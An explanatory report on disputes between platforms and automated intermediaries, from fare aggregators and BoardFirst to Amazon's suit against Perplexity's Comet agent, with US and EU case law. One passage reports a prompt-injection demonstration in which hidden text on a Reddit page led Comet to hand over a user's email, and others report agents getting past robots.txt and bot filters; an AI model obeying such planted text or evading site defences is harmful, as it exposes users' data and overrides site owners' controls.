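# What past fights over fare aggregators, ticket bots and sneaker bots suggest about access for AI agents

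## What do platforms and automated intermediaries fight about?

An automated intermediary is software, or a firm running it, that uses a website on someone else's behalf. Examples include price-comparison services, online travel agencies, ticket bots and AI agents that shop for their users. The website belongs to a platform, a business whose site or app others must use to reach its goods, fares or tickets. For about twenty-five years, airlines, ticket sellers and shops have tried to keep some of these intermediaries out, or to let them in only on the platform's terms. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, with Mozilla and others, cites American court decisions from 2004, 2013 and 2025 in disputes between comparison tools and the platforms Southwest Airlines, Craigslist and Ryanair. Many of the arguments were therefore already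 old when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can shop for its user (*Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, Bloomberg, 2025).

### Information, customers and stock

Intermediaries differ in what they take from a platform. An aggregator takes information. It gathers offers from many sellers and shows them together, often by scraping, which means using software to collect data from web pages instead of getting it through a channel the site provides. A fare-comparison site copies an airline's prices and then typically sends the traveller to the airline to buy. This takes no seats from the airline, but the airline can no longer decide where its prices appear or whose prices appear next to them.

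A booking service takes over the supplier's relationship with the customer. An online travel agency (OTA), a website that sells flights or rooms supplied by other companies, handles the order and often the payment, and the traveller may turn to the agency when something goes wrong. The airline may have no good way to contact the passenger or sell them a checked bag. Perplexity once did something similar on a small scale. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) said that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make it hard for those customers to return goods.

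A bulk-buying bot takes scarce stock, such as front-row seats, away from other buyers, while copying a fare leaves it available to the next reader. A bot is a scripted program that performs fixed actions on a site, usually faster or more often than a person could. Speed is most valuable at a limited release, a sale of scarce goods at a fixed price below what buyers would pay, because whoever checks out first can resell at a profit.

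Real firms mix these roles. An AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task on a user's instruction, can fill any of them depending on what the user asks for. Amazon has compared agents like Comet to online travel agencies and food-delivery apps, which would make them booking services. The comparison is only partly right, because when an agent shops through the customer's own account, Amazon still gets the order, the payment and the delivery address. But it loses the customer's time on its pages, which is worth a lot.

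### What the platform wants and what the user wants

Automated visitors cost money to serve. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that bots make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic, and lists higher hosting fees and lost advertising revenue among the costs to sites. Users share the platform's interest in limiting this traffic, since an overloaded site is slow for everyone. But the cost argument is much stronger against a crawler that repeatedly copies a whole catalogue than against an agent that buys one pack of batteries. In his letter, Kaba attributed Amazon's costs to tracking, investigating and blocking Comet, and did not mention overloaded servers.

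Fraud is another mostly shared worry, since neither a shop nor its customers want thieves trying stolen passwords on accounts. AI agents add a new route for fraud called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page and the agent's model treats it as an instruction. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay by a former Mozilla engineer, describes a demonstration in which a Reddit page containing such text led Comet to hand over a user's email. The engineer doubts that this risk explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage. He asks whether Amazon worries in the same way about browser makers who are slow to fix such flaws.

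Platforms and agents conflict most over advertising and add-on sales. A shopper who scrolls through a results page sees sponsored products, and an airline customer sees offers of bags and seats before paying. An agent can skip all of these. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), advertising brought Amazon $68 billion in the previous year, around a tenth of its revenue. In a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said Amazon cares more about showing people ads, sponsored results and upsells. Perplexity is a rival, and Amazon's own stated reasons are security, transparency and service, but Amazon has a clear incentive to protect its advertising revenue. There is also some older evidence that platforms don't always show customers what suits them. In a 2016 ProPublica investigation cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reporters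 wrote a program that posed as an Amazon shopper without a Prime subscription and collected product listings. They found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers.

Control of price and service is harder to classify, because it can help users or work against them. In remarks quoted by Retail Dive, Amazon's management said that third-party agents lacked a customer's shopping history and often got prices and delivery dates wrong. Kaba added that Comet did not let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way. If true, those are defects that users would want fixed too. But a platform that controls how its prices appear can also keep them off comparison pages, and comparison is one of the main things users want from an intermediary, along with lower prices and less clerical work. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop,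 2026) describes a later dispute as part of an industry fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

Fair allocation matters only when stock is scarce, and the conflict is then between users. Most fans want a sale in which a person at a keyboard has a chance, while people who use bots, more often resellers than fans, want the opposite. The seller receives the same face value from either group, so blocking bots mainly protects its goodwill.

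### How a browser asks for a page

To show a page, a browser sends a request to the site's server, the computer that holds or assembles the site's pages. The server sends back the page's code, and the browser turns it into text, pictures and buttons. A click may send another request. Each request comes from an internet address (IP address), and the server sends its reply there. The request normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text in which the visiting software gives its name and version.

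Any program can send any user-agent string. Browsers have sent misleading ones for decades, because sites used to search the string for familiar names and withhold features from browsers that lacked them. Educated Guesswork points out that Chrome's own string also contains the names Mozilla and Safari, and that the smaller browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's. Perplexity's browser, Comet, did the same. Amazon considered this a disguise, and it did have that effect. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant.

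*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a measurement study, found that about one site in five refused a visitor whose user-agent string declared it to be an AI agent, and that most of these refusals stopped when the same agent claimed to be a browser. Few agents are easy to verify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that the makers of only 7 of 30 agents publish both a stable user-agent string and the IP addresses the agent uses.

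Robots.txt is a short public file in which a site lists which programs should keep away from which pages. Martijn Koster came up with it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The file is only a request, and the IETF's formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, says, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules against two OpenAI programs, one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question and one that serves OpenAI's search engine. A company that wants to be seen as well behaved may comply, but the file doesn't block software that ignores it. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues on websites they had built for the purpose, all six AI agents got past both robots.txt and a filter on user-agent strings.

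Logging in changes more than any of this. Anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without an account. When a customer logs in, the site sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters tied to that customer. The browser returns it with every later request, so the customer doesn't have to enter the password again. The cookie gives access to the order history, saved addresses and checkout, and software that uses it looks like the customer to the site. Account holders have also agreed to the site's terms of service, which form a contract, and the platform can suspend their accounts. American judges have also drawn a line at the login when applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which also allows civil suits.

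### What an AI agent does that a script cannot

A ticket bot's author writes down the steps in advance, such as opening a page, choosing a section and pressing a button. The program is very fast but fails when the button moves. An AI agent starts from a goal instead, such as "order the cheapest charger that arrives by Friday". Software around the language model sends it the instruction and a screenshot or the text of the current page. The model returns an action, such as a click at a particular spot. The browser carries out the click, the software sends the resulting page to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent has ordered the charger or stops without ordering it.

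This makes the agent slower than a script but far more adaptable. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, standard browser-scripting tools failed when a site put up a challenge their instructions did not cover, while two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through every defence when they ran on one particular model. Agents also look more like ordinary visitors than scripts do. *FP-Agent* (Wang and Vekaria, 2026), which had seven agents book flights, shop and use a forum, notes that such agents typically work through real browsers, unlike traditional bots.

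Platforms can therefore no longer keep software out by refusing a company an API, an interface through which other software may use the platform on set terms. Before AI agents, a company without an API had to write a scraper for each site and repair it after every redesign. An agent works with the page that the site already shows to people, so one general-purpose agent can visit thousands of online shops whose owners have never dealt with its maker.

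### Agents on the user's computer and agents on the provider's

A local agent, such as Perplexity's Comet, works in a browser on the user's machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which took Perplexity's side, described Comet as an ordinary browser and an assistant inside it, both on the user's computer, plus AI systems on Perplexity's servers that work out what to do next. Only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon. "Local" therefore refers to the browser's location, though the model usually runs elsewhere.

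A remote agent works in a browser on the provider's machines. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, is an example. Each user's agent gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta (2026) says the machine also stores the credentials for the services a user connects, and that Muse continues longer tasks after the user closes the app.

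A site trying to spot automated visitors first sees the difference between local and remote agents in their internet addresses. A local agent's requests come from the user's home or office connection and benefit from any good reputation that address has. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent, which is remote, always connected from one company's data centres, and such addresses are easy to flag. Two other remote agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, were less conspicuous because they used residential proxies, which relay traffic through household connections. Each connected from more than thirty networks.

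The difference affects who counts as the visitor in law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Perplexity was unlikely to have "accessed" Amazon's computers under the CFAA, because the user, with the assistant's help, contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's own servers never did. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) recommends that makers of agents avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit, but remote agents work through such connections.

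The court confined its ruling to one statute and one product, so it does not establish that remote agents are unlawful and local ones safe. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman cited two older cases that do not fit that distinction. In one, a cable company ran a video recorder on its own equipment, but the court treated the customers who pressed the button as the ones making the copies. In the other, from 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, a maker of ticket-buying software, even though ticket brokers operated the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG, as Goldman reads the unclear facts. Educated Guesswork argues on technical grounds that where the model runs is a poor guide to who is responsible. Amazon would hardly be happier if Perplexity shipped a smaller model that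 ran entirely on the user's computer, and a provider could steer a browser on a customer's machine towards ends the customer never chose.

### The earlier disputes as evidence

The fights over fares, tickets and sneakers provide too few comparable cases for statistics, and those cases are not a representative sample. A dispute leaves a record when somebody sues, a legislature acts or a reporter takes an interest. Platforms that tolerated an intermediary or made a deal early mostly left no record, and neither did small developers who gave up after one lawyer's letter. Facebook's 2020 threat against the makers of Friendly, a small alternative browser, is on record partly because lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote a public letter about it. Quiet blocking is even harder to trace, since most of the refusals that *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* measured appear in no published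 policy. The surviving record therefore probably makes open conflict look more common, and courts more important, than they were. It shows fairly well what moves each side had available and what happened after they made them, but not how often platforms and intermediaries got along.

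## Which laws can a website use to keep automated visitors out?

The United States has no general law on automated visitors. The BOTS Act of 2016 covers only ticket sales, so other websites have had to adapt older claims, chiefly trespass, computer hacking and breach of contract. Each claim requires the site to prove something different, so a site can win on one and lose on another over the same visits. Most of the leading cases come from California, where many of the big platforms have their headquarters.

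### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels protects movable possessions, such as servers. To win this kind of claim over a computer system, the owner must prove that the defendant intentionally interfered with the system without authorization, and that the interference caused damage. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to an early aggregator in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000).

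Bidder's Edge was a company of 22 people whose website let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. eBay was willing to license the service, but it wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a shopper ran a search. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site repeatedly and keep its own copy of the listings, which made searches faster. When the talks failed, Bidder's Edge stopped listing eBay's auctions, then started again in November 1999 after it saw other aggregators showing them. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through rotating proxy servers.

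Bidder's Edge was making about 100,000 requests a day to eBay's site. Bidder's Edge estimated that this was at most 1.11% of eBay's traffic, while eBay estimated at most 1.53%. eBay could not point to any resulting slowdown or extra expense. Judge Ronald Whyte rejected its lawyers' comparison of the crawler to an army of robots checking prices in a competitor's store, because the robots would be invisible and make up fewer than two in every hundred customers. He still granted an injunction, mainly because he expected other aggregators to follow if Bidder's Edge went unchecked, and their combined load could slow or crash eBay's site. The order barred Bidder's Edge from copying the auction database with automated programs without eBay's written agreement, but let it collect listings by hand. eBay had to post a $2 million bond in case the injunction later proved wrongful. Bidder's Edge appealed,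 but it closed its site in early 2001 and settled for an undisclosed payment to eBay, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California made the claim harder to win. A former Intel engineer had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. The emails annoyed managers and took up staff time, but they did not damage Intel's computers or slow them down. The court held that without such harm there was no trespass. It also refused to count the hours staff spent trying to block the messages, because otherwise any owner could create an injury by spending money to prevent one. Judge Whyte had written that the law gives nobody a right to use even a small part of another's computer capacity. The court said that this remark, taken alone, misstated the law, and that his ruling rested on the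 threat that others would do the same. The vote was 4–3, according to Holland & Knight's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003).

A site suing for trespass now needs evidence of harm to its servers. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes public web pages and sells the data along with scraping tools. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the trespass claim in May 2024 because X had merely asserted that its servers suffered. X then alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic but 99% of requests to some parts of the site, and that it had to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity as a result, at over $100 million a year. Alsup let the claim go ahead in November 2024. Trespass therefore remains a threat to companies that scrape on an industrial scale. A claim against an AI agent that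 opens a dozen pages to buy one charger is much less likely to succeed, unless a court accepts Judge Whyte's argument about imitators and adds up the load from millions of such agents.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In the kind of CFAA suit that websites usually bring, the site must show that the defendant intentionally accessed an internet-connected computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, and obtained information. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion can count towards the $5,000, though California trespass law excludes similar spending. This may be why Kaba's letter to Perplexity emphasized the cost of tracking, investigating and blocking Comet. Some claims still fail because the site can't show enough loss, and in 2025 a judge overturned Ryanair's jury verdict against Booking.com for that reason.

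Most of the argument has been about the word "authorization". The CFAA does not specify whose decision counts when a customer lets a company use her account and the platform refuses. The Ninth Circuit sided with the platform in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website where people could see all their social media accounts in one place and post to several at once. Users gave Power their passwords so that it could log in for them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their credentials, and that Power's access after the letter was unauthorized. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website Does Not* (2022) calls the decision one of the most problematic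 for the internet, saying it helped Facebook lock up its users' data. Power's situation was similar to that of an AI agent that shops through its user's account.

The Supreme Court then read the statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The court held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as restricted files or databases. Opening a permitted file for an improper reason does not count. But the justices left open whether the barrier has to be technical, like a password, or can also be a written policy. If a policy is enough, a platform could still try to put parts of its site off limits by changing its terms.

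In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without an account. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and argued, citing *Power Ventures*, that any scraping after that was unauthorized. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, the judges sorted computers into those open to the public, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. Public profiles belong to the first group, so there was no permission for LinkedIn to withdraw. The case was at a preliminary stage, and *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares* (Crocker, 2022) reports the holding as being that the CFAA "likely" does not bar such scraping.

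Under these decisions, the CFAA gives a shop little help in keeping automated visitors off product pages that anyone can view, and more help with pages behind a login. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling for Perplexity depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and it did not overrule *Power Ventures*.

### Breach of contract

hiQ won its appeal and still lost the war. After the case returned to the district court, Judge Edward Chen found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. It ended in December 2022 with a consent judgment, a court order that both sides accept, which included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray note. There is no contradiction between the two results. Under the CFAA, it mattered that LinkedIn had left the profiles open to everyone. Under contract law, it mattered what hiQ had agreed to,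 and a company can promise to stay away from something that is open to everyone else.

To win a contract claim in California, a site must prove that a contract existed, that the site did what the contract required of it (or had an excuse), that the defendant broke the contract, and that damage resulted. A contract is easy to prove when the visitor has ticked a box or clicked "agree", but many sites also claim that people accept their terms just by browsing. Alsup's May 2024 order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* explained when such terms bind a visitor who never clicked. If the visitor did not actually know of the terms, the site must have displayed them conspicuously, and the visitor must have done something that clearly showed agreement. If the visitor knew of the terms and used the site anyway, courts have consistently enforced them.

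This rule protects ordinary people much more than it protects companies that run automated intermediaries. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to hold visitors to the terms of the loan-comparison site LendingTree, because the site's design had prevented "mutual assent". Bright Data could not use that defence. Alsup held that it was a sophisticated business and knew X's terms at all relevant times, so they bound it even if it had closed its X account. A company that receives a lawyer's letter quoting a site's terms will find it hard to claim later that it never saw them. Assent was harder to prove in the earlier *eBay* case, where Judge Whyte thought it unclear whether Bidder's Edge had ever accepted eBay's user agreement, or whether the agreement had banned robots when the crawling began.

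Whether scraping breaches a site's contract depends on how the terms are worded. Meta sued Bright Data over scraping from Facebook and Instagram, and Judge Chen, who had ruled against hiQ on contract, ruled for Bright Data in January 2024. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*, he held that Bright Data had not broken Meta's terms, either while it had accounts or after it closed them, because it had collected only public data while logged out. Courthouse News reported that Meta lacked adequate evidence of scraping from inside an account. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the ruling as an interpretation of Meta's own terms, so another site could draft broader ones. Meta dropped the suit the following month (Silicon UK, *Judge Dismisses X Lawsuit Against Data-Scraping Firm*), so the ruling was not appealed.

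A website may also struggle to prove damage. X's contract claim over access failed in May 2024 for the same reason as its trespass claim: X had not shown that the visits caused it any loss. In November Alsup accepted as plausible both the strain on X's servers and the loss of API fees that Bright Data's customers would have paid if they had not been able to scrape. The second theory could help any platform that sells approved access, because it can use its prices to measure its loss. But it may not always work. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes an appeal in which a Ninth Circuit judge questioned the contract damages X sought from two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech.

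A platform can also sue a toolmaker for tortious interference, even if the two have no contract. The platform must have a valid contract with someone else, such as a user. The toolmaker must know of that contract and intentionally act to bring about a breach, and the breach must happen and cause damage. X brought this claim against Bright Data for selling tools to X's users, and the part about access survived in November 2024. For a company that makes AI agents, this could matter more than its own agreement with the platform, because the maker of a tool is an obvious defendant when an account holder has promised not to use automated tools.

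### When copyright overrides a site's terms

X had complained about both the visits to its servers and the copying and sale of what was on them. Alsup let X rewrite its claims over access but rejected those over copying because he found that they conflicted with federal copyright law.

Alsup started from the fact that X's users keep the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X publish the posts but not stop others from copying them. X could have taken ownership, but Alsup noted that this would have risked its legal protections as a publisher of other people's material. Instead, X banned copying in its terms, which Alsup thought would create a private copyright enforceable against almost anyone who used the site. He thought it would also override users' right to decide who copies their posts, prevent fair use (the copying that copyright law allows without permission),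 and stop people copying facts that the law leaves free to all. He applied the last point to follower lists, which X conceded were probably not original enough for copyright. By the same logic, an American airline might struggle to use its terms to stop people copying its fares, though it could still object to how they accessed its servers.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog that welcomed the ruling, called it one of very few in which a court asked whether a site's terms obstruct the purposes of copyright law. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) described it as arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. Under the more common test, as described in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026), federal law overrides a state claim only if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and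 the state-law right is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. A claim with an extra element, such as a promise about how to use a site, usually survives.

Judge Trina Thompson, in the same district as Alsup, applied that test in March 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. Reddit had accused the AI company Anthropic of scraping its forums to train the Claude chatbot. Thompson found that Reddit's user agreement restricted the method and purpose of access, which made its contract claim different in kind from a copyright claim, and she sent the case back to state court. She found an extra element in each of Reddit's claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*. Her order carries less weight than its language suggests. She was deciding where the case belonged and relied on allegations that Anthropic had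 not yet had to answer, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Federal judges also resolve doubts about that question in favour of state court. Anthropic raised the copyright argument again before a San Francisco judge that August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

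### Database rights and contracts in Europe

European sites have a claim that American ones lack. Under a 1996 EU directive, someone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing all of it or a substantial part. The right lasts 15 years and does not depend on originality. Two rulings have made it less useful to airlines and shops. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count, so an airline cannot count what it spends on setting its own fares and timetables. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), a case about a search engine for job advertisements, the court added that the copying must threaten the database maker's chance of recovering its investment.

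In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that the Database Directive does not stop a company from using a contract to restrict use of a database the directive does not protect, subject to national law. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared low-cost flights and charged a commission on bookings. It took data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts doubted that either copyright or the database right protected Ryanair's data. PR Aviation argued that the directive gives lawful users of a database some minimum rights that no contract can take away, but the Court held that those rights exist only where the directive protects the database.

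Oddly, this means the owner of an unprotected database may have more freedom to write restrictive terms than the owner of a protected one. The European judges left the use of unprotected databases to contract, which is nearly the opposite of Alsup's view. He thought a website may not use its terms to restrict the copying of facts that copyright law leaves free. An aggregator copying fares might therefore have a defence in San Francisco that it would lack in Amsterdam.

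### Have contract claims outlasted hacking claims?

*Van Buren*, *hiQ* and the August 2026 ruling all narrowed the CFAA, the federal hacking law, and some claims under California's own computer-access law have failed too. One court dismissed such claims in a scraping suit by the website Famous Birthdays but let its copyright claims continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Famous Birthdays Website Drops Data-Scraping, Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Courts have narrowed the CFAA partly because it carries criminal penalties, so a broad reading in a dispute between two companies could also make criminals of ordinary users. Contract rulings don't carry that risk, and the Ninth Circuit noted in its decision for Perplexity that Amazon remained free to enforce its terms.

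The main exception is access behind a login. *Power Ventures* still applies in the Ninth Circuit to a company whose own servers enter users' accounts after the platform has told it to stop, and many remote agents work in roughly this way. X also added a CFAA claim against Bright Data, alleging that the company used fake accounts to reach non-public pages. The claim survived in November 2024, but that is weak evidence of its strength because Bright Data did not contest it at that stage.

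Contract claims have survived, but more narrowly than the hiQ judgment might suggest. They work best when the defendant logged in or demonstrably knew the terms, and when its access cost the site a measurable amount. A platform that complains mainly about the copying of public facts has a weak case in some American courts and a better one in Europe. Trespass is an exception to this pattern. After *Hamidi*, websites could hardly sue for it, until X revived the claim with evidence about its servers.

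Some platforms have turned instead to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Google sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, under the DMCA, but a judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the copyright owners' authority. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a case brought by video creators, who sued ByteDance for scraping their own work from YouTube, survived a motion to dismiss. The DMCA may help authors more than the platforms that host them, and it is of little use to a shop whose pages are mostly prices.

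All these rulings deserve some caution, because few of the scraping cases reached a trial and two judges, Chen and Alsup, wrote many of the most important opinions. eBay won a preliminary injunction and then settled, hiQ accepted a consent judgment, Meta dropped its case, and the X and Reddit orders came before either side had proved its facts. Sites also have a remedy that doesn't require a lawsuit. In the May 2024 order dismissing X's complaint, Alsup quoted *Hamidi* on an owner's right to use reasonable force to protect a possession even from harmless interference. He wrote that the law generally lets X use address limits, detection software and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs.

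## How did US airlines control who could show and sell their fares?

Before the web, most Americans bought airline tickets from travel agents. By the early 1980s, most agents looked up flights on a computer reservation system, a terminal linked to a central database of many airlines' schedules, fares and available seats. Airlines owned the main systems, including American's Sabre and United's Apollo, and both companies had been putting terminals in agencies since 1976. An airline that wanted agents to sell its seats therefore had to appear in a competitor's aggregator.

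### Ranking on the travel agent's screen

A travel agent who asked for flights from New York to Detroit got a list several screens long and rarely read to the end. American's research in 1982 found that agents picked a flight from the first screen 92% of the time, and from the first line more than half the time. The airline that owned the reservation system wrote the program that ordered the list, so it could give more weight to whatever its own flights did well, or push a competitor down. New York Air, a small low-fare airline, started flying to Detroit in 1981. Its flights soon dropped to the bottom of the list in Sabre, American's system, its bookings dried up and it abandoned the route. Robert Crandall, American's president, defended the practice before Congress, saying that displaying American's flights preferentially was the competitive reason for having built the system.

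The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated airlines, banned this kind of ranking in 1984. Under its rules, a system owned by an airline could not order flights by airline identity. It had to apply the same criteria to every airline and charge participating airlines fees that did not discriminate between them. The owner still chose the criteria, so it could pick ones that favored its own timetable.

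The rules made sense only while airlines owned the reservation systems. American spun off Sabre in 2000, and the last US airlines with a stake in a system sold it in 2003. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, concluded that independent owners had much less reason to favour one airline, and that the internet gave airlines another way to reach travellers. The department let most of the rules lapse in January 2004 and the remaining bans on biased display that July. From then on, an airline's place on the screen depended on its contract with the system.

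By that time airlines had their own websites, where they paid no booking fee and nobody else ranked their flights. They offered some of their cheapest fares only on these sites, and outsiders soon began using software to find those fares.

### American v. FareChase

FareChase, a small New York company, made software that searched airline websites for fares, and licensed it to firms that arranged business travel, including American Express and the reservation system Worldspan. American Airlines sued FareChase in a Texas state court for scraping "web fares" from its site. The airline relied on trespass to chattels and on terms of use that FareChase had never clicked to accept, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Preliminary injunction in American Airlines v. Farechase Inc*. In March 2003 Judge Don Cosby ordered FareChase to stop scraping until a trial that July.

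Sabre, which had belonged to American three years earlier, joined the case on FareChase's side. It was a FareChase customer and had an interest in showing agents every fare American sold. But it did not depend on FareChase. Business Travel News' *Court Halts FareChase Access To AA.com Pending July 7 Trial* reported that a Sabre subsidiary had announced a new product that week, built on another company's scraper. The injunction against FareChase did not stop that company.

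FareChase and Sabre appealed, then asked the appeals court to dismiss the case. The Texas Court of Appeals did so on June 26, 2003, less than two weeks before the trial date (*Sabre Inc. and FareChase, Inc. v. American Airlines, Inc*). MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, noted that FareChase stayed in business but stopped showing American's web fares. The tool was still useful enough without them for Yahoo to buy the company in 2004.

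### Southwest v. BoardFirst

BoardFirst is the closest of these cases to a personal AI agent because it did a task for one customer at a time, with that customer's consent, whereas FareChase collected information for anyone who wanted it.

Southwest Airlines passengers boarded in groups and chose their own seats. They could check in on Southwest's website from 24 hours before departure. The first 45 to do so got an "A" boarding pass at no extra charge and boarded first, and everyone else got a "B" or a "C". Kate Bell ran a business called BoardFirst from her kitchen in Phoenix. Customers gave BoardFirst their confirmation codes, and it logged in for them when check-in opened. It charged $5, but only if it got them an "A" pass.

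In December 2005 Southwest wrote to Bell that its website terms forbade commercial use. Bell continued, and Southwest sued in federal court in Dallas in 2006. Its spokeswoman told reporters that the airline feared losing control of its seating inventory and did not want customers giving personal information to an unconnected firm, according to AviationPros' *Southwest Sues Web Site That Promises Better Seats*. Southwest also had a fairness argument, since each flight had only 45 "A" passes and each one that BoardFirst obtained pushed another passenger back. In AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines Sues Web Site Over Cut-In-Line*, the spokeswoman said customers worried that they would soon need to pay a third party to get an "A" pass. The worry was reasonable, since at least a dozen other sites offered the same service.

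In September 2007, the court granted Southwest judgment on its contract claim without a trial, even though Bell had never clicked "I agree" and the terms were behind a link in small black print at the bottom of the homepage. According to Martin Samson's summary in his online law library, the court treated the contract as starting with Southwest's letter, because Bell then knew that using the site meant accepting the terms and kept using it.

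BoardFirst's main defence was that it was acting for passengers who had the right to check in and had asked it to do so for them, so it was not an outsider to the site. According to internetcases' *Court shuts down BoardFirst.com for violation of Web site terms of service*, the court rejected this because a passenger could authorise BoardFirst to act for her but could not waive a condition that Southwest had put on the use of its own website. BoardFirst also argued that a ban on "commercial" use would cover every visit to an airline's site, since every visit serves the airline's commercial purposes. The court was not persuaded by this either.

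Many people found the result odd. One reader of Consumerist's *Boarding Pass Site Gives Up Legal Battle Against Southwest* (2007) asked how the airline could stop a paying passenger from having someone else do the typing, and whether a parent could still print a child's boarding pass. The parent presumably could, because Southwest's terms allowed personal, non-commercial use. BoardFirst broke those terms by charging $5 for the service. It may not have used a bot. In *BoardFirst Shuts Down*, a thread on the travel forum FlyerTalk, one user wrote that the company checked people in by hand. Nobody in the thread confirmed this, but it wouldn't have affected the contract claim, because the terms ruled out commercial use by a person as well as by a script.

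Southwest also had to show harm. The court accepted that passengers who used BoardFirst would visit Southwest's website less often, and so would buy fewer extras and see fewer advertisements. Because nobody could measure that loss, money could not make up for it, and the court permanently barred BoardFirst from the site. The Dallas court asked for less proof of loss than X later had to give in California, and its reasoning about harm would apply to nearly any agent that shops for its user.

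Southwest's hacking claims had more mixed results. The court wanted further argument on authorization and on whether the airline's investigation costs were reasonable before deciding the CFAA claim. It did find that BoardFirst had broken a Texas computer-crime statute by using Southwest's computers for a purpose Southwest had not agreed to. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of reasoning for the CFAA in *Van Buren*, but a state statute can define consent differently.

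Bell gave up in October 2007 and predicted that Southwest would start selling "A" passes. Her prediction nearly came true in September 2009, when Southwest began charging $10 each way for EarlyBird Check-in, which automatically reserved a boarding position before general check-in opened (Southwest Airlines, 2009). Customers could now buy what BoardFirst had offered from the airline, at twice the price. People who paid still boarded ahead of people who didn't, which was the unfairness Southwest had complained of, but now everyone could see the offer and Southwest kept the money.

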